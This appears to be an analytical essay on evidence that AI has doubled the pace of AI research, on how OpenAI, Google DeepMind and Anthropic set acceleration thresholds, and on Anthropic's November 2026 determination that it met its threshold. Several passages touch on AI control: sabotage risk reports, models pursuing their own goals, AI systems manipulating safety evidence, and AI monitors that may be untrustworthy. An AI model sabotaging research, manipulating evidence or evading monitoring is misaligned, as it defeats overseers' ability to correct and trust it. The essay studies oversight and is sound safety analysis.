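|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.1x | 1.45x |
| 2x | 6.3x | 2.5x |
| 3x | 16x | 4x |

Extra compute makes such a difference because the two exponents add up to 1. If labor and compute both rise 2.5-fold, so does software progress, and labor doesn't have to rise by the square of 2.5. Cotra assumes that compute growth has not sped up. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, the uplift Cotra's argument needs at the start falls from about 6 to 2.5, though it would still have to rise as ideas got harder to find.

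The table also follows Cotra in giving labor and compute equal exponents. A smaller exponent for labor would raise the required uplift further, and if the required uplift were high enough, that would be a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling.

Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x uplift that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. This is weak support because staff may be overestimating. When they reported 4x in the spring, Greenblatt estimated 1.55x. If they are now overestimating by the same factor, the true uplift is about 4.7x. That would still be very large by the standards of a year earlier, and more than enough for a doubling if experiment compute also grew.

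The last step is the least secure. Cotra's account of diminishing returns means that the uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace. For progress to compound, the uplift has to grow even faster, which depends on whether feedback has passed the critical point. METR's main fit since October 2025 is a single, steeper straight line, which implies that progress is faster than before but no longer accelerating. If dprkay is right that the pace went from about 1.5x to 2x during 2026, that would be better evidence of compounding, though with so few models the difference could be noise.

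Rising spending may also account for part of the growth in uplift. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that AI use among the top tenth of its researchers by usage doubled between July 10 and August 15, to about $7,500 per researcher per day at the prices outside customers pay. Five more doublings at that pace would take about six months and raise the figure to $240,000. Cheaper models would offset some of this, but spending can't keep doubling every five weeks for long.

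None of this shows that the extrapolation is wrong. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. It also heard of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important contributions to model training on its own, though it could not yet do so as of October. The people who follow this most closely had also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Superintelligence within a year is worth taking seriously, but the argument for it works only if every step holds, and there is little public evidence for most of them.

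### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, with zero meaning perfect prediction.

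Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimate of 2x for Anthropic may seem low by comparison.

But pretraining is only one source of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about loss and publishes Anthropic's own curve.

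A large change in one source of progress can therefore produce a much smaller change in the total. In a made-up example, a company's models gain 15 ECI points a year, 2 from pretraining and 13 from later training. If pretraining's contribution rises sevenfold, to 14 points, and nothing else changes, the total becomes 27 points a year, 1.8 times the original rate.

The ratio is also large because the earlier pace was close to zero, so dividing even a modest new pace by it gives a large multiplier. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

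In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was just catching up. The company had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The model that ended this period, code-named Spud, appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming together at once. Fixing the pretraining problem would have let OpenAI apply all its accumulated improvements and use much more compute within a few months, even if AI had not sped up the research.

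One of OpenAI's data points fits this explanation. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had already reached that level before going back to weaker base models. But a backlog runs out, so if loss is still falling this fast in late 2027, catching up will no longer be a good explanation.

The measurement may be slightly off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can shift the loss if uncorrected. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the whole bend in the curve.

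OpenAI's benchmark scores show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a possible explanation that METR researchers proposed on December 5, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, so its score depends both on how well it predicts text and on how much it gains from thinking for longer. If newer models gain less from longer thinking than older ones did, they could predict text much better without scoring much higher. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than it does its usual research.

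## Speedup thresholds in company safety policies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety policy that calls for new precautions once AI contributes enough to AI research, but their thresholds differ widely. If AI doubled a company's overall rate of progress, the company would reach Anthropic's threshold and probably one of Google DeepMind's. It would still be well short of the point at which OpenAI promised to halt development.

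The comparison below uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective July 8, 2026). The security levels come from a scale by the think tank RAND, on which level 4 should stop most attacks by well-equipped states.

| Alarm point | What has to happen | Compared with | For how long | Action |
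|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time | Progress in 2024 | Several months, for the faster pace | Halt development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
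| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates | Not stated | Security level 3 and a review of the case for safety |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Human teams | Not stated | Security level 4 and the same review |
| Anthropic, substitution | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Its own staff | Not stated | Security projects, monitoring, reports and outside review |
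| Anthropic, acceleration | Overall progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | The pace it would expect without much help from AI, and its fastest sustained pace without it | Not stated | The same |

Greenblatt's formula gives rough estimates of the labor uplift needed. With compute growing as before, a fivefold speedup of overall progress would take an uplift of about 34, compared with 5.3 for a doubling. OpenAI's lower level would be reached much earlier. If each AI assistant counts as one more colleague, and doubling the staff raises effective labor by 50 percent, overall progress at that level would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

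OpenAI therefore attached a drastic action to a distant event. Anthropic's threshold triggers a milder action, and the company reached it four months after writing the current definition. Google DeepMind gives no figure, so its staff have to decide what counts as substantial. Its acceleration level also applies only once AI has sped up progress, whereas Anthropic can act on a speedup it expects.

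### Anthropic's thresholds before 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The closest thing was a threshold for AI that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It also added a threshold for AI research, because rapid and unpredictable advances in AI might outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks.

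A model would reach the new threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic defined that acceleration as two years of growth in one year, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold growth in a year.

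In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research and development (R&D) threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered the dramatic acceleration. At AI R&D-4, the company had to identify the main risks of its models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced those risks. AI R&D-5 also required security strong enough to keep states from stealing the model.

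In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the company crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would have to stop.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

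### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic was finding hard to rule out. It keeps a more distant threshold for AI research, similar to the old AI R&D-5, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

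Models near the old threshold still faced some scrutiny. Anthropic created a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage, and promised a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. But Version 3.0 changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

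Under the recommendations, a developer at the research threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed teams and its own staff up to the chief executive, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument should also show that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and it should account for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

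Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The concern is reasonable, since catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. But a company with a less careful competitor can use the same argument at any level of danger. An outsider could say in advance what the earlier policy required Anthropic to do before it continued, but under version 3.0 those requirements depend partly on what Anthropic believes about other companies.

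### What has to double

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left it unclear what "AI progress" meant. On April 2, Anthropic issued version 3.1 to specify that the term means progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means growing 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

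Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers became twice as productive and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would improve about fivefold a year instead of threefold. Effective compute would grow about 15-fold, far short of 81-fold. To reach 81-fold, researchers would have to become about 7.4 times as productive. Anthropic said that the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but for anyone who had read version 3.0 as referring to productivity, it made the required productivity gain much larger.

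What counts as doubling the rate of progress also depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's example uses a baseline of ninefold growth a year, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. The ninefold figure is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's own progress. The company had estimated 35-fold annual growth for 2018 to 2024. Growth of 81-fold a year is only about 1.24 times as fast as that, and doubling the 35-fold pace would mean about thousandfold growth.

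In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced the fixed historical period with a new baseline, the rate of progress it would expect without significant contributions from AI. It also added the substitution test, so it would reach the threshold if it had AI capable of replacing its research staff or if its pace of progress doubled.

Measured against a counterfactual baseline, AI can double the pace of progress even when progress is hardly faster than it used to be. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on some scale before AI helped with research. Ideas have since become harder to find, so the models would now gain only 8 points a year without AI, but with AI they gain 16.

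Under version 3.1, this company would have counted as doubling its rate of progress. In version 3.4, issued on July 8, Anthropic ruled out such cases by also requiring the pace to be double the fastest rate sustained without significant AI contributions. This company would then need to gain 30 points a year. Anthropic argued that AI's growing help could just offset the growing difficulty of research, leaving the pace constant. It wanted the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it admitted had been hard to define.

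The revision makes sense if the purpose is to detect a visible acceleration. But it would miss a loop like Burtsev's weakly supercritical one, in which AI's help amplifies itself for years while the pace of progress hardly changes. Anthropic's version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend be likely to produce greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it be capable of doing so.

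### What meeting the threshold required

By November 2026, Anthropic could meet the acceleration test only if it determined that all of the following were true:

1. It observed or expected as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline rate.
2. The pace was double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and its fastest rate without them over at least three model generations.
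3. It was plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
4. If the trend continued, even greater acceleration seemed likely.

The third condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, so Anthropic could meet it without settling the dispute between METR and Tadepalli over AI's share. The fourth condition is harder because it requires a judgment about where the trend is heading. The test sets no minimum duration for the doubling. The three model generations apply to the baseline, presumably to stop one unusually good or bad release from setting it.

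The word "expect" lets the company act before the speedup appears in its results. This is useful because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, researchers have already built the models that produced them. But outsiders may have to trust the company's determination, because the evidence for it can consist of private forecasts.

Anthropic makes the determination itself. Its responsible scaling officer oversees the policy, interprets unclear passages, and shares responsibility with the chief executive for approving Risk Reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, receive those decisions but don't normally have to approve them.

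### What Anthropic planned to do at the threshold

Version 3.4 lists Anthropic's plans for this level of capability. The company would carry out ambitious, sometimes unconventional security research projects to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers, and it had already launched these projects by April. It would also reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems.

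It would also examine its models systematically for dangerous goals, partly by studying their internal workings. Its own testers would have to become better at getting around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty program, which pays people to find such weaknesses. It would publish its findings in Risk Reports that at least one independent expert had reviewed.

None of these plans is to pause development. Anthropic promises to delay development only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

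Both conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence of a safe lead in late 2026, with OpenAI also reporting rapid progress. The other condition requires good information about the private safeguards of every frontier competitor. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it, but the decision would be its own.

### METR's objection to the February report

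Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but thought the report had not adequately supported it. One problem was that Anthropic had argued as though the danger came from full automation, overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

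This gap was surprising, since the policy Anthropic published the same month set its threshold at a doubling of progress. It was also worth pointing out, because six months later Anthropic said it had met the threshold through acceleration, while its best released model did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one survey question as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had used only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

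So both sides were relying more on the model's limits than on a measurement of how fast research was going. METR recommended that Anthropic run a better survey and report other measures that might give earlier warning.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, covered the company's models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast.

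ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document by a security blog, found that the company rated the risk from automated research as low but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, so passing them no longer revealed much. Anthropic had to rely more on trends and judgment just as the answer was getting close to the threshold.

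The private version of the report, which Brinsa compares with the public one, was less reassuring. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from the private version, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

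METR was right about the wording, because Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 was consistent with its public statement that the speedup was less than 2. But a reader could equally have taken the statement to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the speedup might already be above 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what the review called the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a doubling of the research pace is a sign of dangers to come and doesn't make the current models catastrophic.

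The 1.97 figure did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July either, because it came from one indicator and the company also had to judge AI's role and the likely course of the trend. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it by then. Both organizations credited AI more with sustaining the speedup than with starting it.

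In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for conceding versions of his objections in its August report without changing the conclusions. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review, though it had had the power to do so since April. METR still reviewed the section on automated research, but its review came out almost three months after the report. In late September, before that review was published, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5x.

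### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26, 2026. In it, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Events then moved quickly:

| Date | What Anthropic or METR published |
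|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic's original filing: no current model designated as over the threshold |
| November 2 | First amendment: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment that progress was about twice as fast, and its review of the August report |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card: this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
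| November 10 | Second amendment: Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold |

In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic also changed its warning about noticing an acceleration too late. It now said that it had already failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. This was at least as important as the forecast for anyone hoping to use the threshold as an alarm, because the company with the best data had been late to notice its own progress speeding up.

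Cotra argued on November 6 that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met the threshold. Three days later, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

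Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy's wording supports him, since the acceleration test concerns the pace of progress and covers expected doublings. But the November 10 filing no longer included the earlier sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model, so readers could not simply combine the two documents into one clear position.

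The public also has little to check the determination against. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The forecasts METR saw were redacted. METR's estimate for October makes a doubling believable, but it covers past progress and can't show whether the forecasts are sound.

### Consequences by early December

The determination led to few public changes. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only Anthropic's safety pages would have missed the news. Companies have a strong reason to keep a prospectus up to date, because they can face legal claims over misleading statements in it.

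By early December Anthropic had not announced a pause or a delay in response. This did not break its policy, which requires neither. Some of the planned precautions, such as the security projects, were already under way. Its next Risk Report was due between mid-November and mid-February, three to six months after the last.

An external review may become mandatory at that point. Anthropic promises a full review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would keep a reader from judging the risk. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they must receive every section without redactions, except those required by law or needed to protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days.

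But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. The company's November conclusion was about its pace and its expected models, and it said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, the company could have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review. The promises to delay development use the same definition of "highly capable", although one also covers a model that Anthropic will develop imminently.

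This looks like a drafting problem left over from version 3.0, in which the threshold depended on what one model could do. When Anthropic added a test based on the pace of progress, it kept consequences that depend on individual models. Anthropic could fix this by applying the determination to its next major model, or by stating which model it expects to cross the threshold.

The July revision also reduced the number of people who can check the company's reasoning. Anthropic used to promise its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The company says some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a fast-growing organization. The revision also requires the company to disclose, in general terms, every redaction in the public version.

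### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, before any of the prospectus statements, Amodei called on the industry to slow down at the frontier. Brinsa writes that Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The threshold is supposed to detect this process, so by November Anthropic had formally reported the condition that worried its chief executive.

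Anthropic did not slow down unilaterally in response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company whatever others did, but would limit the pace of development only as part of an industry-wide effort. That is consistent with Amodei's appeal to the industry and with the reasoning behind version 3.0.

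Mowshowitz thinks the filing also reveals a conflict. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", his term for achieving recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If so, a doubling of the research pace calls for extra precautions but is also a sign that the business plan is working. Anthropic can want everyone to slow down and still race until they do without contradicting itself, but its investors and employees have a financial reason to hope that an agreement to slow down never comes.

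Anthropic's filing also warns that as Claude takes on more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" that people could then find hard to understand and control. Anthropic plans to log and monitor all critical development to address this risk. The plan relies on AI to search the logs, so it would be weakest if the monitoring AI were itself untrustworthy.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to keep commercially sensitive details from competitors.

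Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts that some redactions were necessary to get it. He wants Congress to see the redacted material and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would answer McCandlish's objection better than full publication would, if legislators could examine the forecasts without passing them on to competitors. It would also give the evidence to people who could impose a slowdown on every American developer at once, which Anthropic says it cannot do alone.

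## Whether a rising rate can support an alarm set in advance

Anthropic's crossing of its own threshold changed little that the public could see, partly because the policy required little. A sceptic could offer another explanation, which would apply to any policy of this kind:

1. An alarm needs an event that observers agree has happened.
2. A multiplier that rises gradually provides no such event.
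3. A rising multiplier therefore cannot carry an alarm.

### What a fire alarm adds to smoke

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) supports the first step with a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Latané and Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when they began to cough. In later versions, students responded 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

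Each student was watching the others for signs of worry and saw people trying to look calm. Yudkowsky concludes that the fear of looking foolish held them back more than any doubt about the fire. A fire alarm removes that fear by making it common knowledge that there is a reason to leave, so everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. An alarm can do this even though it is poor evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire, and he considers smoke under a door better evidence.

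He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would never have such an alarm, because people can explain away every sign of it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. AI's first impressive achievements will tend to be on tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so sceptics will often be right to discount them.

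People can explain away Anthropic's doubling in the same way, so it is smoke in Yudkowsky's sense. METR credits AI with most of the doubling, Tadepalli gives much of the credit to chips, and nostalgebraist suspects a training method that OpenAI had used a year earlier. Each has a plausible argument.

But his own account of fire alarms suggests an answer. If an alarm works despite being weak evidence, something else must make people respond to it. A reader of the essay commented that smoke is public too, and that people leave when they hear an alarm because schools have drilled them since childhood. The reader thought that even a semi-arbitrary advance in AI might serve as a signal if people had trained themselves to respond to it. On this view, people have to agree on the signal in advance, but it can be almost any event that everyone can observe.

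### A line on a smooth slope

The second step of the sceptic's argument resembles an ancient puzzle about vagueness. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. The same reasoning applies to a speedup multiplier. A multiplier of 1.00 calls for no emergency measures, and adding 0.01 never turns a safe pace into a dangerous one, so it seems that no multiplier calls for them.

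That conclusion is absurd, although philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Governments set limits without resolving that disagreement. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, but a town with a 30 mph limit can still fine people for driving at 31. The town set the limit in advance, drivers can check their own speed, and a driver who disagrees with the police officer about the speed doesn't get to decide who is right.

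The second step therefore holds for the multiplier itself but not for measurements of it. Nothing special happens to AI research when the multiplier reaches 2, but when an agreed evaluator publishes a reading above 2, the publication is a dated event that everyone can know about.

Some arbitrary thresholds are easier to keep to than others. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon stands out, and each person expects the other to notice that, even though 11:40 would work just as well. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. A doubling stands out more than a speedup of 1.87, and full automation stands out even more, which helps explain why people keep proposing it as an alarm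 point.

Schelling also studied commitment, the advantage people can gain by giving up some of their options in advance. A company close to a threshold of 2 can always argue that 2.2 would do just as well, since the difference is small, and it can repeat the argument at 2.2. A fixed threshold prevents this only if it is hard to move. Anthropic rewrote or clarified its research threshold in February, April and July 2026. It gave a sensible reason each time, but outsiders can't rely much on a threshold that the company revises so often.

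Agreement is also easier to get early. People who disagree about whether AI will soon be dangerous can still sign an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky describes, because those who doubt the condition will ever be met don't expect to have to act on it. Once there is evidence, they will argue about both the evidence and the burden of acting on it.

Few people have such conditions ready. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

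A rising rate can therefore support an alarm set in advance in principle, despite the sceptic's argument. But the alarm would depend on measuring research speed, and the ways of measuring it are inaccurate and slow.

### How likely a crossing must be

METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic had a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The chance that the true value was above 2 depends on how one interprets those three numbers.

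Suppose the uncertainty is log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve. The interval then runs from ln 1.5 = 0.405 to ln 2.8 = 1.030. A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.159. If the center of the curve is the estimate itself, the threshold lies

(ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159 = 0.32

standard deviations above the center, and the chance of exceeding 2 is about 37 percent. But 1.9 is not in the middle of the interval. On a logarithmic scale the middle is √(1.5 × 2.8), or 2.05, and a curve with its center there gives a chance of about 56 percent. The same published figures support both "probably not yet" and "probably yes".

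A promise to act "at 2" is therefore incomplete until it names a probability. With as much noise as METR's estimate had, and the center of the curve at the estimate, the choice of probability makes this difference:

| Chance of being above 2 that sets off the alarm | Estimate needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.63 |
| 25% | 1.80 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.45 |

If the true multiplier doubles every two years, it takes 14 months to rise from the lowest of these estimates to the highest. At any time in those 14 months, a company could honestly claim to have kept its promise.

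The probability at which the company should act depends on how bad it would be to miss a real doubling compared with acting on a false one. If missing one would be nine times as bad, the company should act once the chance that the doubling is real reaches 10 percent. Inviting outside auditors is a small burden and should need only a small chance. Halting development is a much larger burden, so a company could reasonably ask for more certainty first, though not as much as it would if waiting were harmless.

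Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how likely it must be that the speedup exceeds 2 before the alarm goes off. In August the company described a private figure of 1.97 as "not yet", which in effect sets the threshold at about 50 percent. If that figure was as noisy as METR's later estimate, the, chance that the true speedup was above 2 was already about 46 percent. Anthropic believed the figure was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but probably not to 10 percent. On the speed condition alone, a more cautious rule, such as one with a 10 percent threshold, would probably have gone off in August instead of November.

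Frequent measurement adds false alarms. Suppose the true multiplier stays at 1.6 and a company makes an independent estimate every quarter, each as noisy as METR's. Each estimate has an 8 percent chance of exceeding 2, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is nearly 30 percent. The company could require two high estimates in a row, which would make false alarms rare but would delay a real alarm by three months. Real estimates share much of their data, so an error in one is likely to reappear in the next, and requiring a second high estimate would prevent fewer false alarms than it would if the estimates were independent.

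### Slow readings

Anthropic's policy defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. An analyst who waits to observe that much progress is averaging the multiplier over twelve months, and an average lags behind a rising quantity. Suppose the multiplier has always been 1 and then starts to double every six months:

| Months since the rise began | True multiplier | Average over the past twelve months |
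|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 11.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The true multiplier passes 2 at month 6, but the average doesn't pass 2 until about month 11.3, when research is already going 3.7 times as fast as it originally did. Someone then has to check and publish the result. METR's review of Anthropic's August report came out almost three months after the report, and three more months would take the true multiplier to 5.2.

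The lag does the most harm when the rise is fast, which is also when people most need the warning. In a slower rise, where the multiplier doubles every two years, the average still passes 2 about six months late, but the true value has only reached 2.4 by then.

A shorter average would reduce the lag. In the six-month example, a three-month average passes 2 at month 7.5, when the true multiplier is 2.4. But a company might train only two or three important models in three months, and a trend line through so few points would be very noisy. Because reducing the lag adds noise, there is a limit to how much better statistics can help unless the company also measures more often or measures something else.

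The company could also set the first trigger lower. A trigger of about 1.22 on the twelve-month average would set off the alarm in month 6, when the true multiplier reaches 2. With METR's noise, about one measurement in ten would exceed that trigger even if the true multiplier were still 1. A trigger this low suits a precaution that nobody would much regret taking by mistake.

How low to go depends on how long the response takes. One of the readers who discussed Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people who name a fire alarm for AGI should also say how much warning it would give. For a multiplier that doubles at a steady pace, the calculation is short:

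alarm point = danger level / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose a company wants its protections ready before the multiplier reaches 4, and building them takes a year. If the multiplier starts at 1, the company has to begin work at these points:

| Multiplier doubles every | True multiplier when work must begin | Twelve-month average at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 |
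| 12 months | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The danger level of 4 is made up, but the problem in the first row can occur at any level. If the rise is fast enough, the work has to begin before there is any speedup to measure, so an alarm based on the multiplier would come too late. Some protections therefore have to be in place without waiting for an alarm.

### Signs that come earlier

A leading indicator changes before the capability trend does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, several of which could serve as leading indicators. A company could track how its researchers divide their time between doing experiments and supervising AI, or how much of its compute goes to running AI internally. It could also report compute as a share of all research spending, which should rise as machines replace labor.

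Each of these metrics can mislead. Research staff, for example, may not shrink as AI automates their work. Chan and colleagues expect AI to make the remaining human tasks more valuable shortly before full automation, so headcount could stay high, or even grow, until people are no longer needed. They recommend reading the metrics together because each has different weaknesses.

Tests of research ability are the most direct leading indicators, but they become less informative as models master them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A trigger that depends on one test could become useless just before anyone needs it. A company whose policy relies on tests should state in advance how it will replace them.

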